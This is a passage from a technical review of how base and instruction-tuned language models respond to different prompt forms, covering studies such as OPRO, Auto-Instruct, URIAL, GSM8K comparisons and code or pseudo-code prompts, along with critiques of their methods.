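Suppose GPT-3 scored 70% with its own prompts and 40% with InstructGPT's. If it scored 65% with prompts that InstructGPT proposed and GPT-3 selected, the change of proposer would account for 5 points of the gap and the change of selector for 25. The split could differ if GPT-3 proposed the prompts and InstructGPT selected them, because selection may matter more for one model's proposals than for the other's, so the experiment needs all eight combinations of proposer, selector and tested model.

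The experiment would also have to remove demonstrations before selection, for example by rejecting any candidate that contains an input with its output. Removing them afterwards would put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, since the search might have rejected a good plain instruction in favour of a text with useful input-output pairs. A separate test with only the pairs would show how much they contribute. A fair comparison with people would require them to write as many candidates as each model, and the same scoring model to choose among them.

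A better pair of models, with no difference in code training, existed at the time. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* lists text-davinci-001, which OpenAI tuned directly from the GPT-3 base model, with no Codex model in between.

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) ran the most useful comparison missing for GPT-3 and InstructGPT, but on Google's base model PaLM 2-L and its instruction-tuned version. Its optimizer, OPRO, shows the proposing model the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, along with three example problems. The model writes eight new instructions, and the process repeats for up to 200 rounds. In each run, the same model scored the candidate instructions and executed the best one. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K's school math problems, with text-bison, an instruction-tuned Google model, as the second executing model.

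| Source of the instruction | PaLM 2-L (base) executes | text-bison (tuned) executes |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L | 79.9% | – |
| PaLM 2-L, instruction-tuned | 80.2% | 64.4% |
| text-bison | – | 68.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.5% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4 | 74.5% | 62.7% |
| "Let's think step by step" (human) | 71.8% | 64.4% |
| The longer phrase found by APE | 58.8% | 65.6% |

The base model did as well with its tuned version's instruction as with its own, though the two wordings had little in common. The base model wrote "Break this down." and the tuned one wrote "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." Neither contains a demonstration. With 1,319 test problems, each score has a standard error of about one point, so the experiment would probably have detected a large effect of who wrote the instruction.

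The text-bison model scored two points higher with its own instruction than with the next best one. This is weak evidence that its own instruction works better, because the paper lists the instruction with the highest test score for each pair of models, and the position of the instruction in the prompt also varied.

The last row is the closest parallel to the original swap. Zhou and colleagues had selected the longer phrase using InstructGPT. It scored 13 points lower than the human phrase on the base model, PaLM 2-L, but slightly higher on text-bison. So a prompt selected on a tuned model can fail on a base model even without demonstrations. But this is only one phrase, and it was placed at the start of the answer for PaLM 2-L and before the question for text-bison.

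### Later tests on instruction-tuned models

Later experiments tested whether tuned models do better with their own instructions than with another tuned model's. *Auto-Instruct* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) had text-davinci-003 write 21 candidate instructions per task, in styles ranging from one sentence to a step-by-step guide, and added the original human instruction to the pool. A small separate ranking model, trained on text-davinci-003's results with each candidate on 575 other tasks, then picked an instruction for each test input.

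They then tried the instructions on other models, with three demonstrations in every prompt. The table gives average ROUGE-L scores on 91 tasks. ROUGE-L measures how closely the wording of an output matches that of the correct answer, from 0 to 100.

| Executing model | Writer of the candidates | Human instruction | Random candidate | Selected candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | text-davinci-003 | 60.4 | 60.4 | 62.9 |
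| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 60.4 | 60.4 | 62.3 |
| GPT-4 | text-davinci-003 | 67.3 | 67.1 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 67.3 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| LLaMA-2-chat-7B | text-davinci-003 | 53.9 | 54.2 | 55.9 |

Neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 did better with its own instructions. With random candidates, it made almost no difference which model wrote the instructions. This is the fairer comparison, because the ranking model was trained on text-davinci-003's instructions and might rank those more accurately.

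LLaMA-2-chat-7B, a small open model from Meta, scored two points higher with candidate instructions written by another company's model than with the human instructions. Zhang and colleagues did not compare these with instructions written by LLaMA itself, because it was too weak at following requests to write them. For a model like that, using instructions written by a stronger model may be the only practical choice. But LLaMA-2-chat is instruction-tuned, so the result doesn't show how a base model would respond.

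The demonstrations in every prompt may also have hidden some differences between writers. In tests on text-davinci-003, changing the instruction typically moved the score on a task by 3.1 points with demonstrations and 4.2 without (the median standard deviations across tasks). Even when a prompt had no separate demonstrations, text labelled as an instruction could serve partly as demonstrations, as it did in GPT-3's prompts. For example, on a task about whether one thing is used for another, text-davinci-003 did better with an instruction that included invented examples about a hammer.

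*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) is the nearest modern equivalent, but it has no selection step. It had each model write one instruction per task from three example questions without answers, then tried the instructions on other models. On 23 reasoning tasks, GPT-4o scored 3.5 points higher with its own instructions than with a short task description, 4.6 points higher with Mistral Large 2's, and 5.6 points higher with Gemini 2.0 Pro's. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, at its low and medium settings, also gained more from Llama 3.1 405B's instructions than from its own.

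Each task had only 25 test questions, so differences of one or two points may be due to chance. Still, the results show no sign that GPT-4o needed instructions in its own wording. Models that did well on the tasks tended to write better instructions, while small models sometimes wrote instructions that lowered other models' scores.

Selecting prompts for how well they work on one tuned model can restore that model's advantage over others, though not reliably. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts optimized for DeepSeek-V3 generally helped that model more than Llama-3.3-70B or GPT-4.1. In the chess experiments by Lesort and colleagues, one model's optimized prompt improved the performance of all seven other models, while another's made five of the seven worse.

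All the models in the *Strategy-Induct* comparison had instruction tuning or further training for reasoning. No one seems to have published a full repeat of the GPT-3 and InstructGPT swap using a current base model and its own tuned version. The closest available test of such a pair is the PaLM 2-L result from 2023, which covers only one direction of the swap.

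## How base models are steered: instructions, worked examples and templates

The input-output pairs in the prompts GPT-3 wrote for itself were probably accidental, but people often include such pairs deliberately when prompting base models. They write the beginning of a document in which the answer is the most likely continuation, rather than just asking for the answer.

### One request in several forms

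The continuation depends on what kind of document the prompt seems to come from. A simplified formula shows why:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ over *d* of P(*d* | prompt) × P(answer | *d*, prompt)

Here *d* is a kind of document, such as a list of quiz questions or a quiz with its answers. Suppose the request "Name three rivers in France." has an 80% chance of coming from a bare list of questions, where an answer follows 1% of the time, and a 20% chance of coming from a quiz with answers, where one follows 90% of the time. The chance of an answer is then about 19%. If adding the word "Answer:" raises the probability of a quiz with answers to 98%, the chance of an answer rises to about 88%. These numbers are invented, and a model doesn't explicitly do this calculation, but each method in the table raises the probability of an answer in this way. A slash in the table marks a new line.

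| Form | Prompt | What makes an answer likely |
|---|---|---|
| Bare request | Name three rivers in France. | Very little, since another question may follow |
| Question and answer layout | Question: Name three rivers in France. / Answer: | The label announces an answer |
| Framing document | Answer key for the geography quiz / 1. Three rivers in France: | Answer keys contain answers |
| Demonstrations | Three mountains in Spain: Teide, Mulhacén, Aneto / Three lakes in Italy: Garda, Como, Maggiore / Three rivers in France: | The pattern shows the task, the length and the format |
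| Chat template | The bare request between the markers of a user's turn, then the marker that opens the assistant's turn | Tuning taught the model to answer at this point |

The first four forms are ordinary text, so any language model can continue them. The last relies on training that a base model may not have had. A prompt can combine several forms, and any of them can include an instruction.

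The prompt also affects where the software should cut off the output, since a base model may keep writing after the answer. In the demonstrations example, the model could well add a fourth line about German forests after the one about French rivers, so the software can stop at the next line break. With the question and answer layout, it can stop at the next "Question:" label.

### Prompting untuned models to act as assistants

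Quiz answers are short and have an obvious format, but an assistant must also handle open-ended requests, such as requests for advice. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested whether prompting alone could make a base model handle these. They report that untuned models tend to repeat the user's question, invent further questions, add background or give a poor answer.

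To measure how much tuning had changed a model's predictions, researchers had the tuned model Llama-2-7B-chat answer 1,000 requests. At each token of its answers, they gave the base version the request and the answer so far, then checked how it ranked the tuned model's next token. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The disagreements came mostly early in the answer and involved words of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember".

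Lin and colleagues see this as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the view that tuning mainly teaches a style. But the base model always had the tuned model's words in its context, so the test shows that it could continue an answer that another model had started. That is easier than starting one, because the first few tokens can determine whether the model gives an answer at all.

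The URIAL prompt gives a base model the context it otherwise lacks at the start. It opens with a description of a list of conversations with a helpful assistant, then gives rules for the assistant's conduct. Headings mark each query and answer. Three worked examples follow in the style of ChatGPT, with a friendly opening, a numbered list where it fits and a closing remark. One example politely declines a harmful request. The whole prompt is about 1,000 tokens long and stays the same for every query.

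GPT-4 rated the answers to 800 ordinary requests on five qualities, including helpfulness and factual accuracy, and ChatGPT rated the safety of the answers to 200 harmful requests. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model and prompt | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, layout only | 2.90 | 3.33 | – |
| Base, plain examples | 3.18 | – | – |
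| Base, examples retrieved to match each request | 3.72 | – | – |
| Base, URIAL | 4.33 | 4.74 | 4.63 |
| Developer's tuned version | 4.47 | 4.67 | 4.44 |

With URIAL, two of the three base models beat their tuned versions. Fixed examples in a good style also worked better than examples whose subject was similar to the request's. Some of URIAL's advantage depends on which qualities the judges rated. On Llama-2-7B, safety accounts for nearly a third of the improvement over a prompt that supplied only the layout, and one of URIAL's examples shows the model how to refuse. But the rating for factual accuracy also rose, from 3.14 to 4.16, so the gain wasn't limited to style and safety.

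The result held only partly on other models. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on MT-Bench, a set of two-part conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. The paper compared nine base models with their tuned versions, and the tuned version had the higher average score in all nine pairs. The table shows five of them.

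| Model | First turn, base with URIAL | First turn, tuned | Second turn, base with URIAL | Second turn, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Only two base models scored higher than their tuned versions, and only on the first turn. Lin and colleagues had also found that these two beat their tuned versions. From Llama-2-70B to Llama-3-70B, the base model's first-turn score hardly changed, while the tuned version's rose by 1.59 points. Weak tuning may therefore partly explain why base and tuned models scored nearly the same in 2023.

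The second-turn scores are poor partly because none of URIAL's examples includes a follow-up question. When Zhao and colleagues added one to each example, the second-turn score of the base model Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44, while the tuned version scored 7.73. The same change added only 0.13 points for Mistral-7B v0.2.

### Which parts of the prompt matter

URIAL combines a description, rules, a layout and examples, so its overall score doesn't show which of them helped. When Zhao and colleagues tested parts of it on Mistral-7B v0.2, removing the rules made no clear difference, but removing examples lowered the first-turn score.

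They then changed the contents of the three examples, with these first-turn scores:

| Contents of the examples | Mistral-7B v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Requests without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers without requests | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Answers shifted to the wrong requests | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Answers taken from other kinds of task | 4.13 | 3.73 |
| Correct pairs | 6.99 | 6.95 |

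Examples containing only answers did almost as well as correct pairs of requests and answers. Examples containing only requests did worse than no examples at all, possibly because a list of unanswered requests makes another request the likely continuation. Mismatched pairs also did harm, and adding more of them could make the results worse. With six examples, shifting the answers so that they no longer matched the requests lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score to 2.13, close to the minimum. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with earlier findings on classification, where demonstrations with random labels worked nearly as well as correct ones. Mismatched answers fail in open conversation because they don't show what a good reply looks like.

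How tokens were chosen mattered almost as much as the examples. Lin and colleagues had set the temperature to 0, so that the model always produced its most probable token, and had penalized repeated tokens. With those settings, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 with no examples and 7.00 with the full URIAL prompt. At higher temperatures, which let in less probable tokens, the base model's answers without examples got much worse, while the tuned version's stayed about the same. Testing both models at a typical chat setting can therefore make a base model look less capable than it is.

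Adding examples from a high-quality dataset raised scores until the prompt held somewhere between 10 and 30, after which scores levelled off. Choosing the examples carefully worked better. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates for a fourth example and kept the one with the best MT-Bench score, then searched for a fifth and a sixth. The first addition raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 6.95 to 7.61, and all three together raised it to 7.81, still short of the tuned version's 8.27. Since the search used the benchmark's own questions, some of this gain may not carry over to other requests. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate test, the model won 7.3% of comparisons before the additions, 8.6% with the first added example and 8.2% with all three.

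Llama-3.1-8B followed requests better with 3 to 30 examples in its prompt than after fine-tuning on the same number of examples. Fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best prompt on the first turn of a conversation, though it was consistently better on the second.

### Base models ahead on school mathematics

Judges of chat answers reward style, which tuning teaches. On mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) found that base models did better, sometimes by a wide margin. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, they tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of several open models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All the models reasoned step by step before answering, first without demonstrations and then with eight. The table shows the percentage of problems solved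 in at least one of 20 attempts.

| Model | No demonstrations, base | No demonstrations, tuned | Eight demonstrations, base | Eight demonstrations, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| Llama-3B | 56.7 | 61.9 | 73.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 | 67.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

With no demonstrations, the base version of Llama3-70B outscored its instruction-tuned version by 32.67 points. With eight demonstrations, its lead shrank to 3.86 points, and the tuned version of Qwen3-14B overtook its base version. Munjal and colleagues suggest that tuned models depend on particular prompting patterns, while base models can reason without them.

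But the two sides did not get 20 equally useful attempts. For the base models, the software began each attempt with a different first token, chosen from the most probable ones, and then always took the most probable next token. For the tuned models, it sampled at a temperature of 0.05, which is so low that many of the 20 attempts were probably almost the same. This matters a great deal for such a score. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then:

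P(at least one success in 20) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^20

With 20 independent attempts, a model that succeeds one time in ten would get credit for the problem 88% of the time, but only 10% of the time if all 20 attempts were identical. Munjal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try the base models' sampling method on the tuned models.

They also collected answers from base and tuned models differently. Base models wrote freely, and a small helper model picked out the first final answer, ignoring any further questions the base model invented. Tuned models had to return their reasoning and answer in JSON, a strict data format, and a program repaired small mistakes in it. Something other than mathematical ability seems to have affected the tuned models' scores, because without demonstrations the tiny Qwen3-0.6B beat Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion parameters, by 17 points. Perhaps the larger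 models often failed to put a usable answer in the required place, and the demonstrations showed them how.

A missing chat template could have had a similar effect. Munjal and colleagues print the instruction they gave the tuned models but do not say whether they put it inside the template. If they left the template out, the tuned models were working in an unfamiliar format, and the eight demonstrations would have given them a pattern to continue.

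Demonstrations did not close the gap everywhere. On MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations, one demonstration widened the base version's lead from 6.8 to 19.1 points for Llama3-70B and from 6.1 to 14.6 for Kimi-K2. But some MedCalc figures look unreliable. The base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B, which come from different developers, have the same scores to two decimal places in six of the seven categories, which suggests a copying error.

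On Math-500, a harder set of mathematics problems, tuning helped the small models most, raising Llama-3B's score from 29.0% to 67.2%. For larger models, the result depended partly on the program that marked the answers. The base version of Qwen3-14B beat the tuned version by 10.8 points with one program, but by only 0.8 with another.

The study shows that large base models can reach correct solutions without demonstrations when given 20 varied attempts. It is much weaker evidence that tuning makes a model worse at mathematics, and it doesn't show whether a user who wants a single answer should prefer the base or the tuned version.

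### Comparing probabilities instead of written answers

Reading a model's probabilities directly avoids the problems of sampling and of extracting answers from text. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, did this to test how well models know the statistics of the US population. A typical question is whether a person of a given age and sex has ever used marijuana, with lettered answers. If the model gives the letter for "yes" a probability of 0.01 and the letter for "no" 0.03, the calculation ignores all other tokens:

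estimated share answering yes = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03) = 25%

The method suits base models because it gives a usable answer even when the most likely continuation is not an answer. The researchers averaged over different orders of the answers to cancel out any preference for a particular letter. In a second method, the model picked a range of percentages.

Each task has a score from 0 to 100. A score of 100 means the model's distribution is statistically indistinguishable from the survey data, and 0 means it is no closer to the data than a simple guess.

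Plečko and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of five models (Mistral 7B, two sizes of Llama 3, Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek 7B) on 94 tasks. Overall, each tuned version did at least as well as its base version. Tuning raised scores on a number of tasks from zero to above zero. It lowered scores less often, including in some cases for DeepSeek and Gemma 3.

The benefit was small, and Plečko and colleagues conclude that tuning does not substantially change performance. The best models in the main benchmark averaged only 17 on these tasks with lettered answers, and 33 when they picked a range. Scores cannot fall below zero, so two models that both do worse than guessing on a task count as equal, even if one is much further from the truth.

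These results point the opposite way from those on GSM8K, but the two studies differ in several ways. Knowing how many people smoke doesn't require long reasoning, and the base models weren't given 20 varied attempts. Multiple-choice questions may also suit tuned models better, because tuning data contains many direct questions. Still, the comparison makes it hard to argue that tuning generally hides what a base model knows.

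### The same text or each model's own format

The same prompt may be ordinary text for one model and an unusual input for another, so using it to compare them may be unfair. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) measured how much this difference mattered for tuned models. They tested 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 192 short stories about where a person believes an object is. In one, David stores wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge. The story ends with "David thinks the wine is in the", and the model is right if it gives "garage" a higher probability than "fridge". If David sees the wine being moved, the right answer is "fridge".

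This format is natural for a base model. Larger models did better on these plain stories, but instruction tuning had no significant effect on accuracy after controlling for model size and the amount of training data. The base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 2 13B tied for the best model score, about 74.5%, compared with about 83% for people.

Trott and colleagues then retested the 21 tuned models in a format closer to their training. They put each story inside the model's own chat template, followed by a question such as "Where does David think the wine is?" The assistant's turn already contained the words "David thinks the wine is in the", so the model still only had to supply the place. The small rise in average accuracy, from 59.4% to 62.0%, was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the most accurate models did not improve.

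Suppose *s*(*M*, *f*) is the score of model *M* in format *f*. A researcher can then make two different comparisons:

same-text difference = *s*(tuned, plain text) − *s*(base, plain text)

own-format difference = *s*(tuned, chat template and question) − *s*(base, plain text)

The first comparison shows how tuning changed the model's response to a fixed text. The second is more relevant to someone choosing between the two models. In this study, the second comparison is on average 2.6 points more favourable to the tuned models than the first. This difference is small, but the models only had to choose between two words. The format could matter more when a model has to write a whole answer and decide when to stop.

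It is unclear how much of the gain came from the template, because Trott and colleagues changed the wording at the same time. They report no score for the original unfinished sentence inside the template. Turning the sentence into a question might have helped even without chat markers.

Whether a base or tuned model does better can also depend on small details of the task. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) compared base and tuned Qwen3 models on two grammar tests. In the first, the model must continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", to fit the coming word "accountant". From 1.7 billion parameters upwards, the base models chose "an" correctly slightly more often. In the second, the number of dogs falls from five to one, and the model must continue "Now there" with "is" rather than "are". The tuned models did clearly better on this test, and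 only they eventually chose "is" reliably.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the first test resembles pretraining text, while the second involves arithmetic, which tuning emphasizes. Arithmetic cannot be the whole explanation, because the base models gave the right number even after the wrong verb. They failed to use the number to choose the verb. Only the tuned models received an instruction to repeat and complete the sentence, but Hanna and Ameisen found that this instruction made little difference.

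### Chat text in pretraining data

All these comparisons assume that a base model has seen little or no text in the form of requests and answers. That was reasonable for GPT-3 but is less so for recent models such as Olmo 3, whose base version was trained partly on instruction data. Other developers may have included chat transcripts unintentionally, since people post many conversations with assistants on the web.

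Conversations with assistants in the pretraining data would change which prompts a base model needs. Such a conversation would become one of the likely kinds of document, so a bare request would have a better chance of getting an answer. A chat template could work too if the same markers appeared in the pretraining data. Demonstrations would then matter less for getting an answer and more for setting its style and format.

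It is unclear how large this effect is, because none of the comparisons above measured or varied how much chat text the base models had been trained on. The fairly good scores of Mistral-7B v0.2 and Llama-3.1-8B without examples are consistent with some exposure to chat text, but Zhao and colleagues show that temperature also matters a great deal. A recent base model that answers a plain request may therefore not have learned to do so from ordinary text alone, since its training data may include thousands of examples of assistants answering requests.

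## What code models follow: plain English, pseudo-code and code

Programmers usually put a comment or docstring just before or at the top of the code it describes, so a model trained to predict source code tends to follow a description with matching code. The description then works as an instruction, even though nobody trained the model to follow instructions. A base model trained on web text, by contrast, may respond to a request with another request.

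### Descriptions that work as instructions

*Piloting Copilot, Codex, and StarCoder2* (2022) explains that the usual prompt for a code model is a docstring and the function's signature (its name and arguments). The docstring provides most of the guidance. In *StudentEval*, Babe, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) gave Codex only the signatures for 48 simple programming problems, and its code passed all the tests about 5% of the time on average. Codex had produced a working solution to every one of these problems when given an expert's description.

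A docstring asks for a program, while many prompts ask for an answer. The difference shows when the same task, judging a film review, takes three forms. The first is a plain request:

```
Is this film review positive or negative? "A charming mess."
```

The second is a signature with a docstring:

```
def review_sentiment(review: str) -> str:
    """Return "positive" if the reviewer liked the film, otherwise "negative"."""
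```

The third is pseudo-code, which looks like a program but need not run:

```
def review_sentiment(review: str) -> str:
    """Return "positive" if the reviewer liked the film, otherwise "negative"."""
    # decide what the reviewer thought of the film
    if reviewer_liked_film(review):
        return "positive"
    return "negative"
```

>>> review_sentiment("A charming mess.")
```

An untuned code model might continue the plain request with a second question. After the docstring, it will probably write the rest of the function, which would sort reviews in general rather than give a verdict on this one. The pseudo-code ends with a function call laid out as in an interactive Python session, where the next line shows the result, so the model will likely continue with a verdict. The pseudo-code doesn't define `reviewer_liked_film`, so the model has to judge for itself whether the reviewer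 liked the film.

### Ordinary tasks rewritten as Python

In 2022, Madaan, Zhou and colleagues tested whether code models could do non-programming tasks if the tasks looked like code (*Language Models of Code are Few-Shot Commonsense Learners*). They chose tasks whose answer is a graph, meaning a set of items joined by links. In one, the model plans how to serve pot pies and must show that opening the cabinet comes before taking out the plates. The researchers wrote each step as a Python object and each link as an attribute of that object. Each prompt contained 3 to 30 finished examples and the start of a new one, with no separate instruction.

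With 15 examples, Codex predicted the links in such plans with an F1 score of 56, compared with 49 for text-davinci-002. T5, an older Google model, scored 52 after fine-tuning on 100 examples and 60 after 1,000. When the models wrote whole plans, Codex's wording was closer to the reference plans, but text-davinci-002 matched the shape of the reference graph more often (64% against 53%).

Madaan and colleagues then gave each model both kinds of prompt. The argument graphs in the table show why an argument supports or counters a belief. All scores are out of 100.

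| Model and prompt | Links in plans (F1) | Argument graphs with a valid structure | Argument graphs with the right stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002, text | 43.1 | 33.2 | 7.1 |
| text-davinci-002, code | 49.3 | 33.0 | 15.4 |
| Codex, text | 44.5 | 38.0 | 18.2 |
| Codex, code | 56.5 | 45.2 | 23.7 |

They conclude that combining a code model with a code prompt gains more than the sum of the two separate gains. This holds for links, where the combination adds 13.5 points, compared with 6.2 for the code prompt alone and 1.4 for the code model alone, but not for stance, where the combination adds 16.6 points and the separate gains sum to 19.3. Small differences also call for some caution, because text-davinci-002's scores with text prompts are quite different in the paper's main results, at 48.9 for links and 23.6 for valid structure.

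OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on a Codex model, although Madaan and colleagues treat it as a model of natural language. The table therefore compares an untuned code model with a related model that has been tuned, and cannot show what training on code contributes.

The gain from code prompts did not extend to most other tasks. In *Exploring the Curious Case of Code Prompts*, Zhang, Dugan and colleagues (2023) compared code and text prompts on the GPT-3 base model, Codex and text-davinci-002, using tasks such as question answering, sentiment and summarization. With few exceptions, code prompts were not consistently better. They also found that tuning on text instructions made code prompts perform better relative to text prompts, whereas in the table above the untuned model usually gained more from code prompts. The early success of code prompts probably owed much to the choice of tasks, since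 Python, unlike English, has a natural way to write down a graph.

A model can also follow the format of a code prompt without following its content. In *The Magic of IF* (2023), the open code models CodeGen and StarCoder completed short stories in the required format, but most of the sentences they wrote did not fit the story's premise or ending.

### Pseudo-code compared with plain instructions

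Madaan and colleagues relied on demonstrations, but Mishra, Kumar and colleagues tested instructions without demonstrations in *Prompting with Pseudo-Code Instructions* (2023). They took 132 tasks with English instructions from a public collection and rewrote the instructions by hand as pseudo-code like the film review example. They ran both versions on up to 1,000 inputs per task.

None of the four models was instruction-tuned. The two CodeGen models were trained first on ordinary text and then on code, especially Python. The two BLOOM models were trained on a mixture of 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. The table gives ROUGE-L for all tasks and F1, weighted by how common each label is, for the classification tasks. Both scores range from 0 to 100.

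| Model | All tasks, plain English | All tasks, pseudo-code | Classification, plain English | Classification, pseudo-code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 2B | 26.5 | 33.0 | 23.9 | 35.4 |
| CodeGen 6B | 25.7 | 35.4 | 21.5 | 37.5 |
| BLOOM 3B | 25.0 | 27.9 | 21.4 | 28.8 |
| BLOOM 7B | 24.7 | 29.7 | 20.3 | 28.5 |

Pseudo-code helped all four models, and helped the code models more. With plain English, the larger model in each family did slightly worse than the smaller one. Mishra and colleagues suspect that larger untuned models are more inclined to continue a prompt than to follow its instructions. On question answering, BLOOM did slightly better with plain English than with pseudo-code. The pseudo-code for those tasks often contained little more than "get the answer from the passage".

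These improvements started from very poor scores. A program that always chose the most common label would score 36.2 on classification, and only CodeGen 6B with pseudo-code beat that. The experiment shows that pseudo-code made small untuned models fail less often, but it does not show that pseudo-code makes a capable model better.

### Code form or clearer detail

Unlike a plain instruction, pseudo-code has code syntax, descriptive names, comments, separate steps and an obvious place for the answer. Mishra and colleagues removed or added some of these parts and got the following ROUGE-L scores on all tasks.

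| Prompt | CodeGen 6B | BLOOM 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 25.7 | 24.7 |
| Plain instruction with the docstring and comments added | 27.5 | 26.6 |
| Pseudo-code without docstring or comments | 33.5 | 26.9 |
| Full pseudo-code | 35.4 | 29.7 |
| Function declaration only | 17.9 | 12.4 |
| Two examples in plain text | 8.8 | 10.6 |
| Two examples as calls to a function named `func` | 23.9 | 23.2 |
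| Two examples as calls to a function with a descriptive name | 27.5 | 25.0 |

With CodeGen, adding the pseudo-code's English explanations to the plain instruction closed only 1.8 points of the 9.7-point gap between plain instructions and pseudo-code. CodeGen did much better with pseudo-code stripped of those explanations than with the plain instruction that included them. BLOOM scored almost the same with these two prompts, so the form of the prompt seems to matter more to a model trained mainly on code.

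Merely writing the examples as calls to `func` raised CodeGen's score from 8.8 to 23.9, which appears to be even stronger evidence that form matters. But with plain examples, both models scored close to zero on classification, which suggests that they hardly ever produced a valid label. The plain layout may not have shown them where the answer should go, and labels such as "Input:" and "Output:" might have fixed that without any code.

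Mishra and colleagues say they added no steps beyond those in the original instructions, and they attribute much of the gain to clearer instructions. A useful further test would be to write the same steps as numbered English sentences, with a labelled space for the answer.

*Code4Struct* (2022) compared a code prompt with two text prompts that had similar components, one of which also imitated the code prompt's layout. The task was to find the participants in an event and label their roles. Given at least five examples, every model except text-davinci-003 labelled roles better with the code prompt than with either text prompt. Most models showed no clear difference in finding the participants. Code syntax can evidently help beyond the information it carries, but perhaps mainly when the output has named fields to fill.

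*Code Prompting Elicits Conditional Reasoning Abilities in Text+Code LLMs* (2024) converted text problems into code without adding information, and tested three general models, GPT-3.5, Mixtral and Mistral, on five datasets. The models did better with code in 11 of the 15 comparisons, by 8.5 points on average, and worse in the other four, by 4.2 on average. The average gain over all 15 was about five points. Part of the difference for Mistral arose because, on one dataset, it never answered "not enough information" when the problem was in text, but did when it was in code.

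Code also contains English, in its names and comments. *CodeCrash* (2025) tested how well 17 models could work out what a program does after researchers changed its structure or added misleading text. The models relied heavily on the text and often failed to follow the program's logic. So a model that follows a code prompt may well be following the English words in it.

### Docstrings written by beginners

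Experts wrote most of the prompts in these studies, but those in the study by Babe and colleagues came from 80 students who had taken one programming course. For each problem, the students saw the function's signature and a few tests, and wrote a docstring in English. The software sent the docstring to Codex, ran the code and showed which tests had failed, and the students could try again. They wrote 1,749 prompts. Only 187 of 637 first attempts (29%) worked, and the students solved another 185 problems after further attempts.

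*Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used the same student prompts to find out whether wrong words or missing information mattered more.

Researchers swapped technical terms in 953 prompts for other terms that students use, such as "whole number" for "integer". They made 65 such substitutions and sampled 200 programs for each prompt from Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Replacing a loose term with the standard one produced no statistically reliable improvement. Replacing a standard term with a loose one sometimes made results worse, though usually not by much. The most harmful changes altered the meaning as well as the style. For example, in Python a "set" is a different type of data from a list, and printing a value is different from returning it.

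To test the effect of the information in a prompt, teachers of introductory programming listed the facts, or "clues", that a good description of each problem should contain. One problem asked for the total of a grocery bill with sales tax. A student described the calculation correctly, but the code failed because it didn't round the answer to two decimal places. It passed once the student added a sentence about rounding.

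Across 303 series of attempts, the final prompt worked 86% of the time when it contained every clue and 40% of the time when at least one was missing. Students who got stuck repeating the same failures mostly reworded what they had already written. In 33 of the 44 series that broke out of such a loop, the student did it by adding a clue or more detail to an existing one.

The wording experiment is stronger evidence because it changed one term at a time and kept the rest of the prompt fixed. The clue analysis only compares prompts that students happened to write, and the teachers drew up the lists partly by looking at which facts successful prompts contained, which guaranteed some link between clues and success. Still, both results indicate that beginners gain more from checking what they have left out than from improving their vocabulary.

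Wording can still determine the result in individual cases. *Piloting Copilot, Codex, and StarCoder2* gives an example in which GitHub's assistant Copilot was asked for the largest even number in a range and returned the smallest. One student's prompt used the word "planets" both as a general term and as the name of an argument, and the model confused the two.

Missing detail also matters when experts write the prompt. BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, comes in two versions. According to *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025), one gives a detailed docstring with parameter types and usage examples, and the other condenses it into a short request like one a person might type. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that models did 8.5% worse on average with the short version. Missing detail is a more likely cause than the change in form,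 because the short requests leave out examples and rules for handling errors.

### Base and tuned versions of the same code model

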